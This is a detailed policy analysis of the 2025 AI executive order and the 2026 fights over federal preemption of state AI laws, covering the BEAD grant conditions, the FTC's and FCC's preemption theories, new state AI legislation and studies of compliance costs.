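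The administration would have a procedural advantage, however, because Congress made BEAD decisions unusually hard to challenge. Under the statute, only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., can review them, and it must uphold them unless they involved something like corruption, bias or misconduct. The decisions are also exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, which states normally use to sue agencies. A state would reply that these limits apply only to decisions the statute authorizes, not to conditions the NTIA invented, and that courts rarely read a law to bar constitutional claims unless Congress explicitly said so. A court would probably hear at least the constitutional claims, but the case would be harder for the state than an ordinary grant dispute.

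The states have a good argument that they lacked clear notice. In *Pennhurst v. Halderman* (1981), the Supreme Court held that Congress must state grant conditions unambiguously and warned against surprising states with new ones after they have accepted the money. States joined BEAD and learned their allocations in 2023, when nobody had mentioned AI laws. The NTIA could answer that it has not yet released the leftover funds, so states would not be surprised if it gave them notice first, and that they could see from a published list exactly which laws were the problem. But *Pennhurst* requires a clear statement from Congress, and neither answer provides one.

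A spending condition must relate to the program's purpose, but this test is looser. In *Dole* the Court accepted that a higher drinking age would make highways safer, because young people were driving across state lines to drink. It is much harder to explain how SB 53 endangers a fiber line in rural California. Phillips Lytle noted that the order asserts such a threat without explaining it. Even so, the Supreme Court has not yet struck down a spending condition on this ground, and a judge could avoid the question by ruling on authority instead.

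The coercion argument is weaker than some of the order's critics suggest. It comes from *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), in which states that refused to expand Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, stood to lose all their existing Medicaid money. Phillips Lytle calls the AI condition "nearly identical" and attributes the ruling to four conservative justices. Seven justices found the threat coercive, which makes the precedent stronger than the firm suggests. But the Medicaid sums were also far larger. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a state could lose more than 10% of its budget, compared with less than half of one percent in *Dole*.

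California's $440 million is less than 0.2% of one year's state budget, and the state would lose it only once. Smaller states with larger remainders would have a somewhat better case. The states' case would improve much more if many agencies used section 5(b) at once, because a court might then add up the grants.

The states' strongest argument is that Congress did not authorize the grant conditions, and a state that won on that argument would not need the others. Their weakest argument is that the conditions are coercive.

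### California's dispute over net neutrality

In November 2026, California fought the NTIA over BEAD conditions that concerned internet service, not AI. Johnson (2026) reported in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* that the state would take the $1.4 billion for construction while challenging terms that stop it from enforcing its net neutrality and affordability rules. Net neutrality rules require internet providers to treat all websites and apps equally. California was the last state to accept its award.

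Under Condition 50 of BEAD's general terms, the disputed clause, a state that signs agrees not to enforce such rules against any provider that receives BEAD money. Van Schewick (2026) explains in *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections* that the promise lasts 14 years and covers everything these companies offer in the state, including mobile service, not just the lines that BEAD pays for. It also applies to laws the state has not yet passed. About 69% of California's BEAD money was to go to five national companies, including Comcast, AT&T and Verizon. Low-income customers could lose a $20 monthly plan that California required of Verizon when it approved the company's purchase of Frontier. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which opposes the terms, estimates that they could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040.

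van Schewick had urged Governor Gavin Newsom to challenge the clause in court before accepting the money. The state instead accepted the award and reserved its right to bring legal challenges, while the NTIA maintains that the award's terms still control, according to The Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026). A reservation may help the state to show that it never conceded the clause was lawful. It does not by itself remove the clause. The state must also write the same promise into its contracts with providers, so a company could try to enforce it even if a later administration lost interest.

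The NTIA has also told the companies to report any state that leaves out or alters the required contract language, a change that would put the state's whole award at risk, according to Telecompetitor's *NTIA tells BEAD subgrantees to flag states that alter required contract language*.

An AI condition would be harder to defend than Condition 50. Rules for internet providers plainly relate to a program that pays them, and the administration can also point to the BEAD law's text. *Trump admin demands states exempt ISPs from net neutrality and price laws* reported that the administration treats net neutrality as a form of rate regulation, which it says the law does not allow. This reading is strained, because the relevant provision denies the NTIA the power to regulate rates and does not mention the states' power to do so. For a condition on AI laws, the agency cannot make even a strained argument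 from the text.

Condition 50 shows how much pressure BEAD money can put on a state. California signed even though it believed it had good legal arguments, because 270,000 homes and businesses were waiting for service. The leftover funds are less than a third as large and would pay for less urgent things, so the state could more easily refuse an AI condition on them.

### What repeal would change

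The Commerce Department has not issued its list, and the NTIA has not issued its AI notice. If the GUARDRAILS Act passed now, neither agency could spend money on preparing these documents under the order. The review of discretionary grants under section 5(b) of the order would also have to end.

The NTIA could still try to impose the same condition under the BEAD statute alone, by adding a clause on AI laws to the terms for the leftover money and choosing the offending laws itself. The agency needed no presidential instruction to demand, in Condition 50, that states stop enforcing their own laws. The terms containing that clause are dated November 18, 2025, more than three weeks before Trump signed the order.

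Such a clause would be about as vulnerable in court as a notice under the order, because a president cannot give an agency spending authority that Congress has withheld. If a state argued that the NTIA was still carrying out the repealed order, the agency's best defense would be that it had reached its own conclusion about AI and broadband. Roth's testimony in June would support that defense.

Repealing the order would not release the $21 billion either, because the states are waiting for general guidance and the GUARDRAILS Act would not make the NTIA publish it. Setting a deadline for that guidance in a spending bill would help the states more. It might also attract Republicans such as Collins and Cassidy, who signed the September letter but have not backed a repeal of the order.

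## The FTC and FCC theories for overriding state law

Withholding a grant leaves a state's AI laws in force. In sections 6 and 7 of the order, Trump asked two agencies for a basis in federal law for overriding them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, was assigned state laws that change what AI models produce, such as Colorado's. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast networks, was assigned laws that require developers to disclose information, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. By early December 2026, the FTC had published a proposal, but there was no public sign that the FCC had begun.

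### From a ban on deception to preemption

On July 1, 2026, almost four months after the order's deadline, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the comments would help it write a final policy. The comment period closed on July 31. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) still called the statement "proposed", so the FTC has not finished the task Trump set.

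The FTC bases its theory on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. Since 1983 the agency has called a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning it could affect the consumer's choices. *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains how the agency connects that ban to state AI laws.

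The FTC argues that AI companies have told the public "explicitly and implicitly" that their systems try to do what users ask, as accurately as technology and resources allow. A company that quietly trains a model to pursue another goal therefore misleads its users. The FTC's example is a developer that makes a model correct for what the developer sees as "historical injustices" when answering a factual question. Hallucinations, the false statements that models produce by mistake, do not count as deception in themselves because nobody designed the models to produce them.

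The FTC argues that companies that alter outputs because a state requires it cannot use the state law as a defense to deceiving consumers under federal law. In its view, if a state law requires conduct that Section 5 forbids, the two conflict and the state law gives way. The agency concedes that the FTC Act contains no express preemption clause, so it relies on conflict preemption and says a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with federal regulation.

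The FTC says a developer can comply by telling users about the other goal, if the notice is prominent and persistent enough to change what they expect. A sentence "buried in terms of service" may not be enough.

Colorado was an awkward example because the state had replaced its law in May. The FTC acknowledged this but argued that the new law raises similar concerns, since a developer might still be liable when a customer uses its product to discriminate. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) calls the replacement a lighter framework focused on disclosure. That focus makes it odd to accuse the law of making companies hide things.

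### A hiring tool as an example

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants by predicted job performance. An employer uses it to rank 100 men and 100 women and interviews the top 40, who are 28 men and 12 women. The gap arises largely because the software gives lower scores to people with career breaks. State law requires the company to reduce such disparities, so it removes career breaks from the model. The top 40 now includes 23 men and 17 women.

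Under the FTC's theory, the employer is deceived when it relies on the new list. It believes the software ranks people only by expected performance, but the maker has also tried to narrow the gap between men and women without saying so. The employer might have bought a different product had it known. Because the state law prompted the change, the FTC would say that the law conflicts with Section 5. The agency also considers the people on whom a customer uses the software, so the applicants' expectations could matter too.

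Critics first dispute that the change made the ranking less accurate. If career breaks barely predict job performance, dropping them won't make the ranking less accurate and may improve it. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), writing with the attorneys general of 19 other states and the District of Columbia, complained that the FTC never explains why preventing discrimination would reduce accuracy. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, said in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the FTC's claim contradicts more than a decade of work on evaluating AI systems. The critics are right that preventing discrimination does not generally reduce accuracy, but if career breaks did predict performance in this job, dropping them would make the ranking somewhat worse.

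Even then, the law does not require the maker to keep quiet. The maker could comply with both laws by telling employers that it tests for disparities and reduces them, which many employers would regard as a selling point.

The theory works better if the maker adds ten points to every woman's score while advertising that it ranks "on merit alone". The FTC could sue over that false advertisement without any new policy, but the state did not write it. Similarly, if a state banned an ingredient and a bakery changed its biscuits but kept "original recipe" on the packet, the FTC could object to the packet, but that would not mean federal law had overturned the ban.

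### The comments on the proposal

Some commenters shared the FTC's concern. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, wrote that people who rely on AI for consequential decisions deserve to know when its designers had materially different objectives from the ones those people would expect. He thought several parts of the proposal rested on sound Section 5 principles but others departed significantly from the agency's usual analysis. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, treated the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026). One can accept these points and still doubt that federal law overrides state laws.

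The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that has opposed each federal attempt at preemption since the order, asked the FTC to drop the statement. EPIC argued in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that a reasonable consumer expects companies to follow the law, including state civil rights law, so a company that complies deceives nobody. It added that algorithmic discrimination is probably an unfair practice under Section 5. The FTC took a similar view in its recent case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The agency found that Rite Aid's facial recognition system had especially harmed Black, Asian, Latino and women customers, and it faulted the company for failing to test the system's accuracy.

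EPIC's point about expectations is good but not decisive, because applicants may expect a hiring tool to be lawful without knowing what the law made its developer change. EPIC also cites a poll in which 75% of respondents supported making companies prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. The poll measures what people want the law to be, not what they believe about a product they are using.

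EPIC also objects that only Congress can preempt state AI laws, and that the FTC is trying to get around Congress with a policy statement. The FTC can reply that Congress has already acted, because Section 5 is a federal statute and displaces conflicting state law whether or not an agency publishes its opinion. In the policy statement, the FTC would be pointing out a conflict that already exists.

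That reply still depends on a conflict between state and federal law, and disclosure seems to remove it. Arnold & Porter describe how the FTC might next turn to the other kind of conflict preemption, in which a state law obstructs what Congress wanted. The agency could argue that laws like Colorado's push developers to alter outputs in ways they cannot easily disclose in full. This argument has some force for a general chatbot, whose developer may not know which of millions of answers an adjustment has changed. It is much weaker for a hiring tool, because the vendor can describe the adjustment in its contract with the employer. A state law also hardly obstructs a ban on deception just by giving companies more to disclose.

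Other objections concern free speech. In a joint comment with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future, the digital rights group EFF (2026) argued that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI outputs are accurate enough. The groups also worried that a vague standard would let officials pressure developers informally. ICLE, a law and economics research center, also raised First Amendment limits. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to answer that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect.

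That dispute could create a problem for the administration. xAI argues in Colorado that Grok's answers are xAI's own expression, which a state may not dictate. If a court agreed, AI companies would also have a defense against the FTC.

### What a policy statement can do in court

The law firm BCLP points out that a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency issues, which makes it curious that the FTC asked for comments on this one. A company will not break the law merely by ignoring the final version. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) noted in its comment that, to win a case, the FTC would still have to prove that the company made a material misrepresentation or omission likely to mislead reasonable customers. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, argues that deception law covers a company's claims about its model, not the model's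 output.

The statement could still influence companies. Section 5 investigations are expensive, and settlements often bind a company for 20 years. A developer worried about the FTC might do less to comply with a state law, or cite the statement in its defense if a state sues. EPIC says the statement's purpose is to discourage compliance.

In March, the technology policy think tank TechFreedom (2026) pointed out that the FTC's earlier policy statements on unfairness (1980), deception (1983) and deceptively formatted advertisements (2015) carried weight because they summarized settled law. It found that the FTC's consumer protection cases involving AI appear to have produced no decision on the merits from any court, or even from the commission itself, so the agency has little case law to summarize. TechFreedom thought a statement on preemption would in effect be an interpretive rule, which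 is an agency's formal view of what a statute requires.

Courts have generally read the FTC Act as leaving room for state consumer protection laws, which every state has. A valid FTC regulation can override a state law that directly conflicts with it, but judges have kept that power narrow. In *Katharine Gibbs School v. FTC* (1979), a federal appeals court rejected a preemption clause in the agency's vocational school regulation as too broad. In 1990, another appeals court struck down a regulation that would have overridden state restrictions on optometrists, because a state making laws is not one of the "persons" whose practices Section 5 lets the FTC control. The AI proposal partly avoids that ruling because it threatens companies rather than states. But the FTC lost both cases even though it had issued the regulations through a formal process that Congress had authorized, so a policy statement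 would probably not achieve more.

Courts have also refused to let informal agency documents displace state law. In 2009 a federal appeals court allowed a consumer to sue Snapple under state law for calling drinks with corn syrup "natural". The Food and Drug Administration had a policy on the word, but the court held that the policy did not preempt state law because it lacked the force of law. The same year, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Supreme Court declined to defer to the agency's view that its drug labeling rules preempted state lawsuits. The Court explained that the weight it gives an agency's view on preemption depends on how well reasoned and consistent that view is.

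*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) supports the same conclusion. The Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so judges now interpret such statutes themselves. This has a limited effect on the FTC, since policy statements rarely received that deference anyway. But the Court also said that an agency's interpretation is more useful when it dates from around the time of the statute and has stayed the same. Congress banned deceptive practices in 1938, and as recently as the Rite Aid case the FTC was treating biased software as the violation.

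A state law could still conflict with Section 5. The FTC would have a strong case if a state ordered developers to alter answers and forbade them to tell users, but neither version of Colorado's law did that.

### The FCC's disclosure standard

The FTC's theory does not apply to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because a developer can publish a safety framework without changing any output. The national disclosure standard that the FCC is supposed to consider is a more natural fit for overriding those laws. For instance, a standard that required a short annual summary could replace California's 15-day deadline for reporting safety incidents, if the FCC had the power to adopt it.

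The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, can act before the Commerce Department publishes its overdue list, which would start his 90-day deadline. "We're going to initiate a proceeding," he told senators on December 17, 2025, adding that the agency was "open-minded on where that goes". FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be ‘open-minded’ on Trump order* (2025) covered the hearing, where Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, called the agency's authority "very dubious". She said that the Communications Act, the statute that gives the FCC its powers, did not mention AI.

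Gomez also said that the agency had already sought comment on the question. It did so before the order, in an inquiry into obstacles to building wired networks. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), Carr had earlier raised the possibility of using Section 253 of the Communications Act, which bars state laws that prohibit or effectively prohibit anyone from providing a telecommunications service.

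In reply, 23 attorneys general described state laws on subjects such as AI rent-setting, new consumer scams and opting out of automated decisions. They wrote that none was "remotely related to limiting the entry or operation of telecommunications networks", according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*.

Section 253 might apply in an unusual case, such as a state requiring a phone company to get approval for every change to the AI that routes its calls, because that could prevent the company from offering service. SB 53 has no such effect. Section 253 also protects only telecommunications services, which carry a user's information unchanged. A chatbot plainly fits the Communications Act's separate definition of an "information service", which includes a capability for "generating" information.

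The FCC does have some authority over AI in phone calls. In 2024 it ruled that the federal law on robocalls covers AI-generated voices. It could probably require callers to disclose such voices, but that requirement would fall far short of a national standard for AI models.

Precedent is against a broader claim. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), which the attorneys general also cited against the FTC, the Supreme Court held that an agency can preempt state law only within the authority Congress has given it. A federal appeals court applied that principle in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), after the FCC had repealed most of its net neutrality rules and tried to stop states from writing their own. The court ruled that an agency without the power to regulate a subject cannot stop states from regulating it. In January 2025, another appeals court, citing *Loper Bright*, held that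 even broadband is an information service and struck down the FCC's revived net neutrality rules. If the FCC cannot impose such rules on internet providers, it will struggle to justify a disclosure standard for companies whose products merely travel over those providers' networks.

### What repeal would change

If the GUARDRAILS Act became law, the FTC could no longer spend money to finish the statement as a way of carrying out the order. Ferguson could still publish much the same text as the commission's own view of Section 5, since the FTC did not need a presidential order to issue its statements on unfairness and deception. A state might object under the bill's spending clause, citing the July press release, which links the proposal to the order. But courts often decline to review nonbinding guidance, so a judge might not consider the objection until the FTC sued a company.

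After repeal, the agency could still bring such a suit, and any company could still argue that Section 5 preempts a state law. Congress could counter that argument by amending the FTC Act to say that complying with a state AI law is not in itself deceptive.

At the FCC, repealing the order would remove an instruction that Carr has yet to carry out. He raised Section 253 before Trump signed the order and could still propose using it after repeal, but he would face the same objection to his authority as he does now.

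## State legislatures after the order, and the case for one national rule

Most state legislatures finished their 2026 sessions while the Commerce Department was still deciding which AI laws it considered onerous. They introduced more AI bills than in 2025, according to Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted in Levy's (2026) Associated Press article *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*. By midyear they had passed slightly fewer than at the same point in 2025. One of the new laws, in Illinois, is stricter than the California statute that Trump attacked in his draft order.

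### What states passed in 2026

The start-up advocacy group Engine, in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), counted more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states. MultiState counted 1,208 for 2025, though the two groups may define an AI bill differently. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) gives the best comparison for laws because it uses one method for both years. Brennen, who directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, counted 109 AI laws by July 1, down from 121 on the same date in 2025. Twenty-nine states had passed at least one, compared with 39 a year earlier.

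Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, with a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models. SB 315 copies much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act but adds an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. Legislators in California and New York had considered requiring outside checks but dropped them. The Illinois auditor reviews whether a developer follows its own safety policies, so a company with weak policies could still pass. OpenAI, which had opposed similar bills elsewhere, endorsed this one, and it passed almost unanimously. Its sponsor, the Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat, telling the Associated Press that Illinois is "pretty independent."

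States passed more new laws on chatbots than on any other use of AI. In 2025, only California and New York passed companion-chatbot laws. By July 2026, Brennen counted 14 more, eight of them in states where Republicans control the governorship and both legislative chambers. Most require safeguards against self-harm and sexual content involving minors, along with a warning that the chatbot is not human. Republican bills were more likely to require strong age checks and parental controls. Oregon's law went further than earlier ones by letting individuals sue.

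States also wrote rules for particular industries. At least six passed laws on health insurers' use of AI, including Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington. Connecticut and Nebraska restricted the use of AI to adjust prices. Connecticut also required employers to tell job applicants when they are dealing with an AI system, and protected whistleblowers at frontier developers. After the July count, California enacted several bills on chatbots and digital replicas of real people, according to a technology trade association's press release, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026).

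Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination had little success. Colorado replaced its law before it took effect, and Virginia, whose governor had vetoed a similar bill in 2025, settled for a study of independent groups that would assess AI systems. New York's Senate, however, passed a Colorado-style bill and sent it to the Assembly in June. In Florida, the state House refused to take up Governor Ron DeSantis's AI "Bill of Rights", which included parental controls on companion chatbots. The House speaker, Daniel Perez, said Trump had made clear that AI regulation was a federal job.

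### The White House memo to Utah

Perez deferred to the president's general position. In Utah, also a Republican state, the White House went after a particular bill.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, introduced HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act. The bill would have required frontier AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It would also have required them to report serious safety incidents, exposed them to civil penalties, and protected employees who raised safety concerns. *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), a conservative defense of the bill in the Washington Examiner, pointed out that it created no new agency and gave private citizens no right to sue. Utah News Dispatch's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations advance* (2026)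 reported that a House committee approved the bill unanimously.

On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the majority leader of the Utah Senate. The office wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". According to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, White House officials also spoke to Fiefia several times, urging him to drop the bill and telling him that no amendment would help.

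Fiefia said nobody explained what was wrong with the bill, according to NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the White House had raised national security concerns but did not elaborate, according to KUER (2026), a Utah public radio station. During the House debate, Fiefia told colleagues about a teenager who he said had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. The House majority leader, Casey Snider, then moved to set the bill aside, and it never got a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio (2026).

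The bill had unanimous committee support but stalled within weeks of a White House intervention, and Fiefia himself blames the intervention. This is about as strong as evidence of political pressure usually gets, though the memo may not have been the only reason the legislature shelved the bill.

The episode also cast doubt on the administration's promise to leave child safety laws alone. In *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill*, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, accused Sacks of being ready to "steamroll any law that gets in tech's way". Republican legislators also criticized officials who sought "to pressure lawmakers in Utah and other states", in a joint letter quoted in Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). The White House could answer that HB 286 was mainly a frontier safety bill with a child-protection plan attached. The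 progress of Utah's other AI bills supports that reading. Measures on deepfakes and companion chatbots kept advancing after the memo, and Utah later required AI developers to embed data that shows when a photo or video is AI-generated.

The order does not direct anyone to lobby state legislators. It gives the Office of Intergovernmental Affairs no task, and the memo does not cite the order. If the GUARDRAILS Act passed, the White House could still send the same sentence to another legislature and describe that as ordinary politics.

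### Whether the order deterred states

By July, states had passed about 10% fewer AI laws than a year earlier, and ten fewer states had passed any. Brennen cautiously suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing AI laws.

Part of the drop is due to the legislative calendar. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold a regular session only every other year, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, and had none in 2026. Of the 21 states without a new AI law by July 1, another ten were still in session. That leaves about seven that had finished their sessions without passing a new AI law.

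If the threat to broadband money had worked, states with more BEAD funding at stake should have been more cautious, but the allocations are weak evidence that they were. States that had passed an AI law by July had been allocated an average of $742 million, compared with $921 million for the others. The second group still included California, and moving it to the first changes the averages to about $780 million and $874 million. (Brennen reverses these last two figures, which is inconsistent with his own July averages.) The rest of the gap is due to Texas, which had the largest allocation of any state, about $3.3 billion, and no legislative session. The comparison is crude in any case, because the order threatens only the money left over after construction.

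The order may have had more effect on what states chose to regulate. Legislators moved toward child safety and data centers, two of the subjects on which section 8(b) tells the White House not to ask Congress to preempt state laws. Some may have mistaken the exemption for a safe harbor. But parents were already alarmed about chatbots and households about electricity bills, and Brennen expects that both subjects would have received attention without the order.

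The order seems most likely to have deterred state laws on frontier models. A handful of states introduced bills like California's in 2026, and only Illinois passed one. The White House singled out Utah's Republican bill, which did not pass. So the administration seems able to stop a Republican legislature from passing a particular bill when it tries, but the order by itself did little to restrain Democratic legislatures.

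Other pressures could have produced the same pattern. It was an election year, technology companies lobbied hard, and some Democratic governors, including Colorado's, had their own objections to broad AI laws. The counts also exclude bills that legislators never wrote, or weakened in private, because they expected federal opposition. The public knows about the Utah memo largely because Axios obtained it.

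### The case for one national rule

People who want Congress to override state laws usually begin with the burden on start-ups. David Sacks has said that states are going in "fifty different directions". Engine says the main problem for a small company is inconsistency between states more than any single rule, since a firm with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. A commentary in Fortune, *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), adds that state regulation protects the companies states want to restrain, such as Google and Meta, from competitors. In its account, a technology giant already has lawyers in every state and can spread their cost over billions of dollars in sales, while a start-up has to pay for the same legal work out of its first investment round.

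A second complaint is about democracy, since voters in Ohio cannot remove a California legislator whose law changes the software they use. California and New York are such large markets that companies may build their products around those states' laws and sell the same products everywhere. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Congress that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation" (Thierer, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads*).

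Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, turn this into a constitutional argument. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. They argue that Congress should govern the national AI market, while states should police harmful uses of AI within their borders. Congress's inaction, in their view, does not give states the authority to fill the gap with sweeping laws.

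That last point is correct but proves less than it seems to. States already have authority over health, safety and fraud, and *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* made it harder to strike down their laws for burdening interstate commerce. The proposed division would also leave most of the laws of 2026 standing, because they regulate uses of AI, such as how an insurer may deny a claim or what a chatbot may say to a child. The disagreement is over SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which regulate the development of models.

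Competition with China is another argument for one national rule. Trump says that a cluttered regulatory field is too risky while the two countries compete for AI superiority, and Thierer compares a patchwork of state laws to "shooting ourselves in the foot". The Fortune commentary acknowledges that China does not regulate lightly but notes that its rules are the same in every province.

If Chinese companies are doing well under heavy national rules, though, their example supports uniformity but provides little support for light regulation, the other half of what the White House wants. The laws that apply to frontier developers mostly require documents. It is hard to see how a company that spends billions of dollars on training would fall behind because it had to publish its safety plan. The administration has itself been willing to slow companies down. In June 2026 it blocked non-US citizens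 from using two of Anthropic's models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report on frontier AI laws from the think tank CSIS. The China argument is stronger against laws that would make companies retrain or withdraw models, but few states have passed such laws.

### The case for letting states act

Supporters of state authority answer that no national rule exists to replace state laws. The GUARDRAILS Act's sponsors accept that Congress should write one eventually, and DeSantis dismissed Perez's deference to Washington by noting that the federal government was not acting. Removing state laws today would leave a company that builds a dangerous model or a manipulative chatbot with few AI-specific duties. Advocates of preemption reply that they also want a federal standard. Their opponents distrust this reply because the moratorium that most of those advocates backed in 2025 did not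 contain one.

States can also act sooner. Within a year of California's and New York's chatbot laws, legislators in more than a dozen other states had passed their own after seeing what the first two did. CSIS calls states laboratories for AI policy and says the results of their experiments should inform a federal law. California's vetoed 2024 bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. That requirement proved unpopular, and none of the newer frontier bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes it. Illinois is trying mandatory audits, and other states can see how well the audits work before copying them. A mistake in one state does less damage than the same mistake in a federal statute, which Congress might not revisit for decades.

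Colorado is a good test of how well this correction works. Legislators there repaired a law that even the governor thought too burdensome, and they did so before it applied to anyone. But the repair took two years and several failed attempts, and in the meantime companies had to prepare for duties that never took effect. Thierer doubts that the ideal of states as laboratories suits AI at all. A laboratory experiment is supposed to stay in the laboratory, but a California rule on model development affects users in every state.

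Finally, many of the harms occur locally. A tenant rejected by a landlord's software, or a patient whose insurer refuses to cover treatment, needs a regulator who takes complaints, and states have long regulated landlords, insurers and medical licenses. This is a strong argument for most of the laws passed in 2026 but a weak one for frontier safety laws, because the damage from an engineered virus or a cyberattack on the power grid would cross state lines. A federal law would be better for those risks, and the states' best argument for acting is that Congress has not passed one.

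### Studies of compliance costs

Much of the case for preemption depends on how much state laws cost companies. The figures in circulation mostly measure something else.

One of the most common figures is 17%. The App Association (2025), a trade group for app developers, cites "an EU-funded study" for the finding that compliance makes up 17.22% of the cost of building a regulated AI system. The study informed the European Commission's assessment of its proposed AI Act in 2021, three years before the final law. It estimated annual compliance costs of €29,277 for a product that costs €170,000 to develop, and 17.22% is the ratio of those two amounts. Because the AI Act is a single set of rules for the whole European Union, the figure does not measure the cost of complying with a patchwork of different laws.

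According to the Fortune commentary, PerceptIn, a self-driving vehicle start-up, budgeted $10,000 for compliance, then "faced a $344,000 bill per deployment and later went out of business". The figures come from *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023) by Wu and Liu, who were the company's chief operating officer and chief executive. Their three worked examples are a test site in China, a pilot program in a European city and a permit application in Japan. The $10,000 was the budget for the European pilot, which cost $200,000 because each answer to the regulators brought more questions. The $344,000 is an average across the company's projects. None of the examples involves a US state's AI law, and a company that puts driverless vehicles on public roads would expect more scrutiny than one that sells a scheduling app.

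Wu and Liu explain clearly why fixed costs hurt small firms. They imagine a start-up with $2 million in revenue and a larger firm with $20 million, each spending $200,000 a year on compliance. If that fixed cost rises to $600,000, the start-up's operating margin falls from 13% to −7%, while the larger firm's falls from 22% to 20%. The inputs are invented, but the logic is sound and applies to any law without an exemption for small companies. SB 53 exempts small companies from its strictest duties. Engine replies that start-ups build on the largest models and so feel the effects indirectly. That is plausible, though requiring a developer to publish a safety framework does not obviously burden its customers. Wu and Liu want a federal AI agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, which few opponents of regulation would welcome.

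Crenshaw and Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, warned that Colorado's 2024 law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs by 2030 and that similar rules nationwide could mean up to 713,000 fewer. The Colorado figure comes from the Common Sense Institute (2025), a business-minded research group in Colorado. Its researchers assumed, rather than measured, the law's effect on companies' costs, partly because so little data was available. They used an economic model to estimate how a 1% increase in production costs in six industries would affect employment.

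The Chamber's national figure has even less support. Crenshaw and Richards write that the institute "projects a 1% decline in productivity" from the law. In the institute's report, the 1% is an assumption by a Florida think tank, cited in a review of other studies. The institute notes that the Florida estimate rests solely on that assumption, and it applies the same 1% to Colorado to show what would follow if productivity fell by that much.

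The institute's researchers got a much smaller result when they tried to estimate the cost from its parts. They guessed that the law would raise companies' spending on human resources technology by 5% to 10%, or $50 million to $99 million across Colorado, and that the higher figure would mean about 1,500 fewer jobs in 2030. That covers only employment decisions, so it is not an alternative estimate for the whole law. The institute also generally left out any benefit to the people the law was meant to protect. Colorado has since replaced the law, so nobody will be able to check either estimate.

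California's government has published a more careful estimate, for the risk assessments that its privacy regulator requires of businesses. Staff estimated the hours each business would need, priced them at a blended wage of $56.40 an hour, and multiplied by the number of businesses covered. They arrived at $89 million to $354 million in the first year and 15% to 30% of the first-year average in later years, according to *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. The institute's analyst suspects that official projections are too low, and he tested them by asking several language models to estimate the same costs. The models' estimates were often similar to the official ones for the first year but higher for later years. He later used a similar method for the RAISE Act in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*.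 Asking language models is a quick way to find tasks that an official forgot, but it does not replace asking companies what they spent.

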